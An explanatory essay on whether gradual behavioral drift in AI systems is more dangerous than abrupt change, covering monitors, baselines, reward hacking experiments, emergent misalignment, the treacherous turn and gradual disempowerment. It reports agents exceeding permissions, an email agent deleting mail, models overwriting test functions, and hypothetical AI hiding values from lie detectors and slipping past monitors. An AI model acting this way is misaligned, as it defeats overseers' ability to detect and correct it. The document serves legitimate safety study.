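# Why slow behavioral change may be more dangerous than abrupt change in AI systems

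## What counts as slow or abrupt change in an AI system

An AI system can keep changing after deployment. Developers retrain it, rewrite its instructions or swap in a newer model, and some systems store notes on past work and reread them later. Any of this can cause a *behavioral change*, a lasting difference in what the system tends to do in the same kind of situation. Some argue that gradual change can do more harm than sudden change because people notice it late, accept it along the way or find it harder to undo, though people who monitor these systems usually find sudden change more alarming.

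An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, with tools such as email or a database, towards a goal that someone gave it. An agent might at first exceed its permissions in 1% of its tasks, and later in 20%. The rate could jump overnight after an update, or it could rise over 200 days by roughly a tenth of a percentage point a day. The start and end are the same in both cases, so which is worse depends on what happens in between: whether AI systems really change slowly, whether instruments and people detect a slow trend, whether organizations come to accept it, and whether the extra time lets anyone correct it. There is now evidence on each of these points, and some of it counts against the claim that slow change is more dangerous.

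The percentages are invented, but agents do overstep even without an attacker. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test tasks that an agent can finish properly but that also offer a tempting shortcut outside its authority. In their example, an agent told to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to add detail to the draft. The most capable of the 13 models tested overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. This was a stress test, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. "Drift" in the title also means overreach within a single task, whereas the question here is how the rate of overstepping changes over weeks and months.

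### Where behavior can change

Behavior can change in four places. One is the *context*, the text the model is currently reading, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and tool results. This text accumulates gradually, so its influence often grows in small steps. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025), models answered political questions, read long texts on the subject, and answered again. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. In reading tasks generally, the shifts were subtle at first and grew as text accumulated, while debate produced large shifts in the early rounds. Context can also change abruptly. When a developer edits the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the product's behavior changes for all users at once.

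*Memory* is a store of notes or past episodes that an agent writes and later reads, with no change to the model itself. It usually grows entry by entry. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which harmful coding requests succeeded 0.6% of the time before an agent accumulated memory and 20.6% afterwards, which is close to the invented example. The experiment measured only those two points, so we don't know whether the rate rose gradually or suddenly.

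Behavior can also change through a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step moves them slightly, and a developer who tests along the way can watch behavior shift by degrees. Customers get all of these changes at once, on release. The same training run is therefore gradual for the developer and sudden for customers, unless the developer releases many small updates, which makes the change more gradual for customers too. They may not know they are getting these updates, because, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out, a model's behavioral profile can shift while its public name stays the same.

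The last kind of change is replacing the whole model with a new one. This is nearly always abrupt, since any habit of the old model may be missing from the new one. A long series of replacements can still form a trend.

Other papers group the sources of change differently. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) lists an agent's context, tools, base model and environment. Shao and colleagues add the workflow, which is the arrangement of steps a system uses to complete a task. A new tool or workflow usually arrives all at once, as an update does.

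### Two yardsticks for speed

"Slow" means little without a unit, and two units matter here.

The first is the system's normal variation. Language models give different outputs to identical prompts, partly because they choose words with some randomness and partly because of the infrastructure that serves them. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", although it need not involve any change over time. Rates measured over many tasks vary less. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, every model's rate of overstepping had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of less than two percentage points across runs.

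Suppose the operator of the invented agent inspects 100 tasks a day. At a true violation rate of 1%, the operator will find no violations on about 37% of days and two or more on about 26%, even if the agent doesn't change. This random variation hides a rise of a tenth of a percentage point from one day to the next, but not a rise of 19 points overnight.

*Drift* is behavioral change made up of many shifts, each small compared with the normal variation in the system's behavior. A *step change* happens all at once, or between one check and the next.

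The second yardstick is the time between checks. Suppose the agent's rate climbs from 1% to 20% over a week. An auditor who visits once a month finds 1% on one visit and 20% on the next, which is a step change. A monitor that takes hourly readings collects 168 of them during the climb, each about a ninth of a percentage point above the one before, which is drift. Both descriptions are correct. Similarly, the 200-day case is a step change to anyone who checks once a year, so an organization can turn drift into step changes by checking less often.

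Researchers on *concept drift*, which is change in the data that a predictive model has to deal with (fraudsters adopting new methods, say), met this problem earlier. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, proposed to measure separate things separately. Let D(t, u) be some measure of the distance between the state of affairs at time t and at time u. Then:

- the magnitude of the change is D(t, u);
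- its duration is u − t;
- its path length is all the movement along the way, added up;
- its average rate is the path length divided by the duration.

Both versions of the permissions example have a magnitude of 19 points, but they differ in duration and rate. Path length matters when a change reverses direction. An agent that goes from 1% to 10%, back to 2% and then up to 20% has a path length of 35 points and a net change of 19.

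Webb and colleagues call a change abrupt if its duration stays within a limit chosen for the setting. A stock market crash is abrupt, for example, while a recession is not. They also concede that a series of small jumps is hard to tell apart from one extended drift. Defining drift by the size of its steps avoids this problem, because a series of jumps then counts as drift if each jump is too small to distinguish from noise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures duration in data samples instead of hours, which suits AI systems because a busy agent may complete more tasks in an hour than a quiet one does in a year.

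### The speed of a cause and the speed of its effect

Sudden causes sometimes have sudden effects, and slow causes slow ones, but not always. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in which both cause and effect were abrupt. On April 16, 2026, the company added a line to its coding product's system prompt that told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but in combination with other prompt changes, the line lowered the quality of the code. A broader set of tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

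Shao and colleagues give a laboratory example of a slow cause with a slow effect. They let models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had generated, and tested every ten steps how safely the models responded to harmful requests. The safety scores trended downwards during training.

Changes with an abrupt cause and a slow effect are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of its models. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them. This single design decision went on acting, and its effect took months to unfold. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look especially alarming at the time, and rose again with later models. GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never launched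 with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as training data and so strengthen any verbal tics in them. The habit was harmless, so the case is limited evidence about dangerous changes.

The reverse combination, a slow cause with an abrupt effect, occurred when an agent was handling email for Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until told. This had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, as Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). The real inbox was much bigger, and by Yue's own account, quoted in Willison (2026), its size triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces older text with a short summary to make room in the context. The context had filled up gradually, but the instruction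 to wait was lost in one step when the summary left it out, and the agent started deleting mail.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. Across seven models, the rate of rule violations rose from 0% while the rule was in the context to 30% after one compaction. A similar change can happen without compaction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's behavior changes as examples of another behavior accumulate in its context. The behavior changes slowly at first, then rapidly around a transition point, and then levels off.

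The distinction matters in practice because an operator who keeps a careful log of updates has a good chance of tracing an abrupt cause, even one whose effect took months. Such a log would not have helped Yue, because nobody had updated anything. Several abrupt causes together can also look like a slow one. The prompt change of April 16 was the last of three separate changes to Anthropic's products that spring, which each affected different users on a different schedule. Together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and at first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

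### Unwanted drift and intended learning

Much behavioral change in AI systems is intended, and an agent that never changes can fail. Helm and colleagues simulated agents that answer questions whose correct answers change over time. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, no better than guessing, while agents that replaced old notes with newer ones did considerably better.

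Measuring how much a system has changed does not show whether the change is harmful. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a human. The operator can then inspect those requests for problems, though the new outcome may be better than the old one.

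Telling good change from bad requires a standard from outside the system. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses the explicit goal given to its agents as that standard. *Goal drift* is an agent's movement away from such a goal during a task. If an agent managing a stock portfolio puts 80% of its budget into investments that fit the goal in an undisturbed run, and 60% in a run with competing pressures, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score is designed to be zero when an agent moves towards the goal.

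Outside such experiments, the standard is often less clear. The same update can make a model more cautious and less informative. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding product to cut waiting times, then reversed the change a month later because users preferred the slower, more intelligent version. A workable test is to count drift as unwanted if the people responsible for the system would not have approved the whole change if they had seen it all at once. By this test, the drift in the agent that goes from 1% to 20% is clearly unwanted.

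### Monitors, baselines and thresholds

A *monitor* is a procedure that measures behavior as a number at regular intervals, such as the share of each day's tasks in which the agent exceeded its permissions. The *baseline* is the record of that number's normal values. The *threshold* is the distance from the baseline that triggers an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the designer's problem as balancing false alarms against delay, because a tighter threshold catches a change sooner but also triggers more alarms when nothing has changed.

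A common rule, which Helm and colleagues adopt from factory quality control, is to average past readings and raise an alarm when a new reading is more than a set number of standard deviations from that average. For the invented agent, with 100 inspected tasks a day, the average is 1% and the standard deviation is about one percentage point. With a threshold of three standard deviations, any reading above 4% raises the alarm.

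The result then depends on which past readings go into the average. A *fixed baseline* is a record of behavior at one approved date, and operators compare all later behavior with it. A *moving baseline* is a reference that operators keep updating, so that they compare the system with its own recent behavior. *RADE* compares each version with the next, which is the shortest kind of moving baseline. If each of twenty updates changes the outcome for 1% of requests, every comparison shows a 1% change, but the last version may differ from the first on as many as 20% of requests.

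Most alarms respond to the size of a jump, which makes sense because small differences occur every day by chance, and people would soon ignore an alarm that reacted to them. A large jump is unlikely to be chance, and it usually has a date, so engineers have a particular update to examine and reverse. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI contrasts ordinary bugs, which show up as a collapsing test score or a spiking metric and point back to a specific change, with the goblin habit, which "crept in subtly". Moving baselines are also attractive because fixed ones keep flagging legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues found that in a system that adapts to its surroundings, these false alarms make a fixed baseline impractical.

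The overnight jump to 20% sets off an alarm under either baseline. With a fixed baseline, the underlying rate in the 200-day rise passes the 4% line after about a month. But a baseline that averages the last twenty days rises with the rate and trails it by only about one percentage point, which is no more than the usual day-to-day variation.

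## The case that sudden change is the greater danger

An alarm goes off after a change has happened. If the agent whose violation rate jumps to 20% overnight finishes 1,000 tasks a day, it commits about 190 extra violations before anyone reads the first day's results. With the 200-day rise, an agent doing the same number of tasks commits about one extra violation on the first day. An operator who finds 190 unwanted emails can apologize and switch the agent off. Neither step helps if even one violation does irreversible harm, which is usually what people who consider sudden change the greater danger have in mind.

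### Catastrophe between two checks

The philosopher Toby Ord studies *existential risks*, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes harm that only adds up over several events. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes this as an example of the conventional view and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions first weaken society.

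Suppose a system can do irreversible damage once its behavior passes a certain level. If it drifts there gradually, earlier checks will show it getting closer, whether or not the operator acts on them. If it jumps there, the last check before the damage will look normal. More frequent checks shorten the time a jump can go unnoticed, but an agent that can empty an inbox in minutes can still do so between hourly checks.

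Ord's sentence is a definition, so it isn't evidence that sudden changes cause most catastrophes. A decisive moment can also follow a long period of slow change. For example, the context of Summer Yue's email agent filled up gradually before the agent lost its instruction in a single step.

### Test results that no longer apply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, expects a *sharp left turn*. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. Soares thinks the system's alignment, meaning that it does what its developers intend, will predictably "fail to generalize" along with this ability. In a follow-up post, Soares adds that the turn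 will probably break many of the alignment properties a system already has.

If Soares is right, safety tests from before the turn lose most of their value. A test can only cover situations that the testers set up and actions that the system can carry out at the time. A model that can't find security holes will pass a test of whether it exploits them, even if it would exploit them once it could find them. If that ability grows slowly, testers may see clumsy attempts before successful ones, but a sudden jump makes the earlier test result out of date without that warning.

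A common argument for expecting such a turn draws on human evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* summarizes it this way: evolution built human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them, and AI training might likewise produce an inner process that gains abilities faster than the training can add them. The essay rejects the analogy, arguing that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes the AI will have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

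### Aims that leave no earlier trend

Unlike Soares's argument, a better-known one usually requires deception. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a scenario in which self-driving vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents. The accidents become rarer as the machines get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment, where its behavior improves as they raise its intelligence, so they let it out and it destroys them. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

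The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains why the change would come at a threshold. Below a certain level of ability, an agent gains more by cooperating and trading than by force, and its operators can still shut it down or change its goals, so it has reason to seem friendly. Above that level, it can take what it wants and resist its operators. Its aims stay the same throughout, and only what it can get away with changes. A monitor that records behavior would show no change or an improvement until the last moment, so comparing the behavior with a fixed or moving baseline would not help.

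Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its developers tell it to make the project's sponsor happy, and it does so with good answers and a pleasant manner until it becomes capable enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Before that point, even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the plan, because the AI has not yet formed it.

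Some evidence suggests that current models have one ingredient of a treacherous turn, which is the tendency to work out what a grader rewards and adjust their behavior accordingly. OpenAI calls this *reward-seeking*. Training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. A model might do this because it values approval, or because approval protects some other aim, such as avoiding modification. OpenAI's definition covers both motives, so evidence of reward-seeking doesn't establish that any of these models has a hidden aim.

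Other evidence suggests that a trend may exist even where behavior shows none. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheats its tests. The model scored 0% on the paper's main test of broad misbehavior, yet an internal signal the paper calls a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model reading the same test questions. The experiment compares two finished models, so it doesn't show the signal rising over time, but a monitor could measure this signal as well as behavior.

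### Many chances to learn

The fourth argument is that gradual improvement lets developers find each version's faults while it is still too weak to do great damage, and correct them in the next. It also gives lawmakers and the public time to adapt. Developers who release AI in stages cite this as their reason.

In an exchange about *Sharp left turn discourse*, one participant expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly, which lets developers "gain some experience with each successive generation of models" and add whatever the training data turns out to lack. That participant admits that self-improving AI systems could upset this expectation. Another replies that the optimism rests on there having been no sharp left turn so far, which is weak evidence about whether one will come.

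Bostrom's story also fits this argument poorly, because the people in it have years of gradual experience with AI and draw the wrong lesson from it. Small steps help only if the early versions fail in ways that resemble the later failures.

### Sudden onset in training experiments

Bostrom and Soares write about future systems, but experiments on current ones can test the narrower claim that an unwanted trait can appear abruptly during training. The most closely recorded cases involve *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the score it is trained to maximize.

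In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems. The environment graded answers by calling a function named run_tests(), but a flaw let the model replace that function with its own version, which approved wrong answers. The prompt included the function's name but no hint that the model could replace it. Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it cheated on about 79% of test problems. The researchers recorded all 256 answers at every step, so gaps in sampling can't explain the rise.

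The training method explains much of its shape. At each step the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A cheat that is rare seldom gets reinforced, but each time it does, it becomes more common and so gets reinforced more often. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe this with a simple rule. Let S be the shares of answers that are correct, that cheat, or that do neither. Then, in simplified form,

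S at the next step ∝ α × S now + β,

where α amplifies or suppresses what the model already does and β adds new tendencies. Both depend on the answers the model has just produced.

An invented case shows what amplification alone can do. Suppose cheating starts at 0.1% of answers, β is zero and training doubles the odds of cheating every ten steps. The share of answers that cheat is then:

| Training step | Share of answers that cheat |
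|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 70 | 11% |
| 100 | 51% |
| 120 | 80% |

Plotted as a percentage, the share looks flat for the first half of this run and then climbs steeply, but the logarithm of its odds rises in a straight line throughout. Even at its fastest, around step 100, the share rises by less than two percentage points per step, while chance alone typically moves a measurement of 256 answers by about three. The change from one step to the next is therefore drift, but it looks abrupt to anyone who tests the model only before and after training.

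The early part of such a curve can be detected in principle, but doing so takes a lot of data. If 0.1% of answers are cheats, a batch of 256 answers contains one about once every four steps. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one cheat needs about 3,000 answers, and must also recognize it.

Deng and colleagues tested how well early measurements predict when cheating will become common during training. They recorded 325 training runs step by step, using models of two sizes and two kinds of loophole, and defined onset as the first step at which a model cheated in at least half of its answers. A higher cheating rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset, which supports the view that tests before a jump are uninformative. But their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the typical onset in new runs of the larger one with an error of 11.3%,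 while estimates from five real runs of the same training recipe were off by 23.5%. A sudden change can therefore be predictable, at least when researchers already know the loophole and can label each answer that uses it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model's grader a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model began exploiting the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, the exploit became at least 40% more frequent over the next hundred steps. Wang and colleagues nonetheless call the emergence gradual, and they report each onset as a range because it depends on the threshold used. Across twelve reasonable thresholds, the start of self-praise ranged from step 478 to step 492 in one setting, but the start of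 a formatting trick ranged from step 301 to step 443.

There was also an early sign, because the shortcuts that already tended to accompany good answers in the first 60 steps, before any cheating had taken hold, generally took off soonest.

### When narrow training spreads

Cheating on tests is a narrow fault, so *emergent misalignment* is closer to what Soares fears. It occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models and GPT-4o on 5,400 code examples, then had them complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would track the person down with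 a gun.

In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the open models, alignment scores stayed level with those of the securely trained version until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the coding task. This fits the sudden-change view, in which a model learns useful skills first and develops a broad fault soon after. However, only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

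The sampling was also coarse. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint about every five steps, or roughly eight in the whole run, and each step used 128 examples. A decline spread over several hundred examples could fall between two checkpoints. They also counted a checkpoint as safe unless its score was significantly worse than the comparison model's, which can miss the start of a gradual decline. Even so, in five of the seven affected runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

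*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plotted misalignment against training loss instead of training steps. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training examples. In most cases, misalignment rose smoothly as the loss fell. In some runs, the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, and a trait that follows the loss in such a run will look sudden on a graph of steps.

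The type of training data may explain why this seems to conflict with the late fall in DeepSeek-V3.1. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, which is closer to their test questions, all 12 became misaligned early, while they were still learning the task.

The scoring rule can also create an apparent jump. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and saw a spike in misalignment soon after training began. They rated answers from 0 to 100 and counted one as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. Under that rule, a model whose typical answer slid from 90 to 35 would show almost no misalignment, and a further slide to 25 would look like a sudden jump. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that raised the same objection to sudden gains in AI abilities. They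 also looked inside the model for a matching transition, which Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025, but found none they could reproduce.

This weakens the evidence that models change abruptly internally, but it matters less for the danger, because harm often has a threshold too. A user who follows the advice that scores 25 may lose their savings even if the model came to give that advice gradually.

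The experiments that connect cheating to broader misbehavior are the most worrying, but they provide the least evidence about how quickly behavior changes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its coding environments went on to misbehave broadly. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors among the resulting behaviors.

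Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They got the models to cheat fairly consistently, but the broader misbehavior varied. One run of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 12.8% misaligned answers across the tests and reached 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. One run of a larger model, put through the same procedure, averaged 5.7%. The researchers published results for every checkpoint of only one run. For the others, they chose a single checkpoint just after cheating peaked, so readers can't tell whether the misbehavior in those runs appeared suddenly or gradually.

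A better design would take readings more often when the model is changing quickly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes one way to do this, moving forward through a training run and picking the next checkpoint only when the reward has risen by a set amount since the last one. A fast rise in reward then gets as many readings as a slow rise of the same size, if there are enough saved checkpoints to choose from.

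### Which version to compare with

The argument for staged release assumes that someone compares the system at each small step with the version that people originally approved, and better sampling doesn't remove the need for that comparison. Each step gives a developer a chance to notice a problem, but a developer who uses a moving baseline, such as the previous version, may find every difference small and acceptable and approve the problem instead.

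People who think sudden change is the greater danger can answer that developers choose which version to compare later ones against. A company can keep the approved version's test results and measure every later version against them. If it forgets, it can make the comparison later, as long as it has kept the old version. But no choice of baseline helps detect a jump that happens after the last test, because the changed behavior hasn't been tested yet.

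The answer is sound, but a fixed baseline also flags every improvement, as Helm and colleagues found in their simulations. Someone therefore has to examine each difference and decide whether to accept it. The baseline moves each time they accept one and update the record.

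## The case that slow change is the greater danger

A baseline that moves whenever someone accepts a difference can end up far from where it started, although nobody ever approved the whole distance. People who consider slow change the greater danger start from this possibility. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An AI system's behavior can change in steps too small to set off an alarm.
2. People judge each step against the recent past.
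3. Accepting one step makes the next easier to accept.
4. While nobody notices, harm builds up or correction gets harder.

If all four premises hold, a slow change can go further and do more damage than a sudden one, which people would have stopped. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

### What the premises need

Showing that behavior moves in small steps requires measuring the same system many times, with enough samples to separate a trend from noise. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents with long-term memory drifting from their intended behavior over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly in any single one. The survey cites a simulation by Lam and colleagues that treats drift as diffusion. In the simplest kind of diffusion, where steps are equal in size and random in direction, the typical distance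 from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps move behavior about 32 times as far as one step. Lam and colleagues saw significant divergence after roughly 1,000 interactions, which the survey treats as an order-of-magnitude estimate because real inputs may vary more or less than simulated ones. Small steps can therefore add up in principle, but a simulation can't establish that deployed agents take them.

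Evidence about what people compare AI systems with has to come from how developers and operators work. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers an argument a company might make that its next model is safe. The argument is that misaligned behavior did not spread among AI instances in earlier deployments, and the new model is only somewhat more capable, so spread is unlikely this time. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, finds this fairly reasonable if the earlier deployments resemble the next one, but weaker as capabilities increase. In effect, the argument uses a moving baseline for capability, because it compares each new model with the ones before it.

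An experiment could test whether accepting one change makes people more likely to accept the next. It would show one group of reviewers a whole change at once and another group the same change in installments, then count how many in each group accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term *normalization of deviance* for a related process in organizations, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. Individual users may do something similar. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyzes a system that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, and how quickly that happens depends on the system's own answers. A check at launch may therefore show that no single answer can do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do will change with later use.

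The last premise needs evidence that slow changes did damage before anyone noticed, or that they became harder to repair with time. A slow change can involve neither, as with OpenAI's goblins. At the other extreme, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could decline too subtly for anyone to notice until people have already ceded their authority. This is a forecast, and nobody can measure such a loss of control without a formal framework that defines it, which the paper calls for.

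### Three strengths of the conclusion

The claim that slow change is more dangerous can be weak or strong. The weakest version is that slow change can be worse than sudden change, which one convincing case would establish. A stronger version is that slow change does more harm than sudden change when the total change is the same. The strongest version is that slow change is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Supporting that version would require estimates of how often each kind of change occurs and how often it goes uncorrected.

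We can check the claim about equal totals using the invented agent whose violation rate goes from 1% to 20%. At 1,000 tasks a day, the overnight jump causes 190 extra violations a day until someone stops it. With the 200-day rise, the daily count grows by about 0.95 violations each day, so the extra violations total roughly 0.475 × T² after T days.

| Days until the operator stops the jump | Extra violations from the jump | Days the slow rise needs to cause as many |
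|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 20 |
| 7 | 1,330 | 53 |
| 30 | 5,700 | 110 |

If both changes go uncorrected for 200 days, the jump does twice as much harm, with 38,000 extra violations against 19,000. The slow rise does more harm only if it goes uncorrected for much longer than the jump. With a fixed baseline, the rate crosses the alarm line after about 32 days and 470 extra violations, about as many as the jump causes in two and a half days. With the twenty-day moving baseline, the operator may notice nothing for the full 200 days, by which time the slow rise has caused as many extra violations as 100 days of the jump. The claim about equal totals is therefore true for some monitoring arrangements and false for others, even if every violation does the same, repairable amount of harm.

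### Slow harm to a whole society

The strongest claim is that slow change could lead to catastrophe for whole societies. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many lower-severity disruptions caused by AI weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until a trigger causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

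A thought experiment set in 2040 shows how this might happen. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is almost universal, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

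In this story a slow cause has an abrupt effect, so watching for the collapse would give little warning. Someone would have to measure resilience while things still seemed to work. But the hypothesis requires only a modest trigger, and the one in the story is a poor illustration of it. A simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so we can't tell from the story how much the earlier erosion adds.

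Kasirzadeh answers two objections, the first being that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but it lends little support to the idea of an irreversible collapse, because societies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build monitoring that looks for critical thresholds and compounding effects, though such monitoring would need significant development.

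*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any triggering event. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and with it much of the pressure on institutions to serve human interests. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less effect. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

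People might not notice this in time to stop it, according to Kulveit and colleagues, who distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy or grow wealthier while their share of influence shrinks, and general prosperity hides the loss. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. By then the change would be obvious, but people might no longer be able to reverse it.

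Even people who notice the change might fail to act together. A company that insists on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that don't. Power in one area also brings power in others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on influencing regulation and public opinion. This resembles the premise that each accepted step makes the next easier, but here the cause is competition, and people may dislike every step.

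Neither argument requires any AI system to change its behavior. An assistant could answer the same request in the same way for ten years while more and more people and companies handed it their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Both arguments are mainly about society, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a slow change in one system is more dangerous than a sudden one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both, points out that these gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

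*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests a link between individual AI systems and society. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams win because they are more efficient, and their work expresses different values from the work of people alone, economically and culturally important work will move away from human values. The behavior of individual assistants matters in this account, but a constant fault would have the same effect as gradual drift.

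### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) makes an argument about the AI systems themselves. Its Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if the modifications favor versions that score well on alignment, as long as alignment is measured in the same unreliable way throughout.

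They illustrate it with a future AI called Agent-0, which has a long-term memory so that it can work on research for months. Its memories change its values, sometimes because it reflects on moral philosophy and sometimes for no reason it can identify. At first the changes are obvious, and developers train them away. As the agents become more strategic, they hide their new values, so the developers use lie detectors and adjust the training until the detectors stop firing. But the memories keep growing, and the agents' values change again.

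Each round of correction removes the agents that the detectors catch and leaves the ones they miss, so hidden misalignment becomes more common over time. Better detectors slow this process but don't end it. Developers can only try to reduce the random variation that causes drift, or improve their detectors faster than misalignment gets past them.

The first reason to expect such drift comes from an analogy with entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of heat, and the random motion of molecules scatters the heat until the pot is as cold as the room. On this view, an aligned AI system is also an unusual arrangement, so random changes to its weights or memory should tend to make it less aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out. Similarly, developers can keep a system aligned by selecting against misalignment,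 but selection with any fixed set of tests may eventually stop working.

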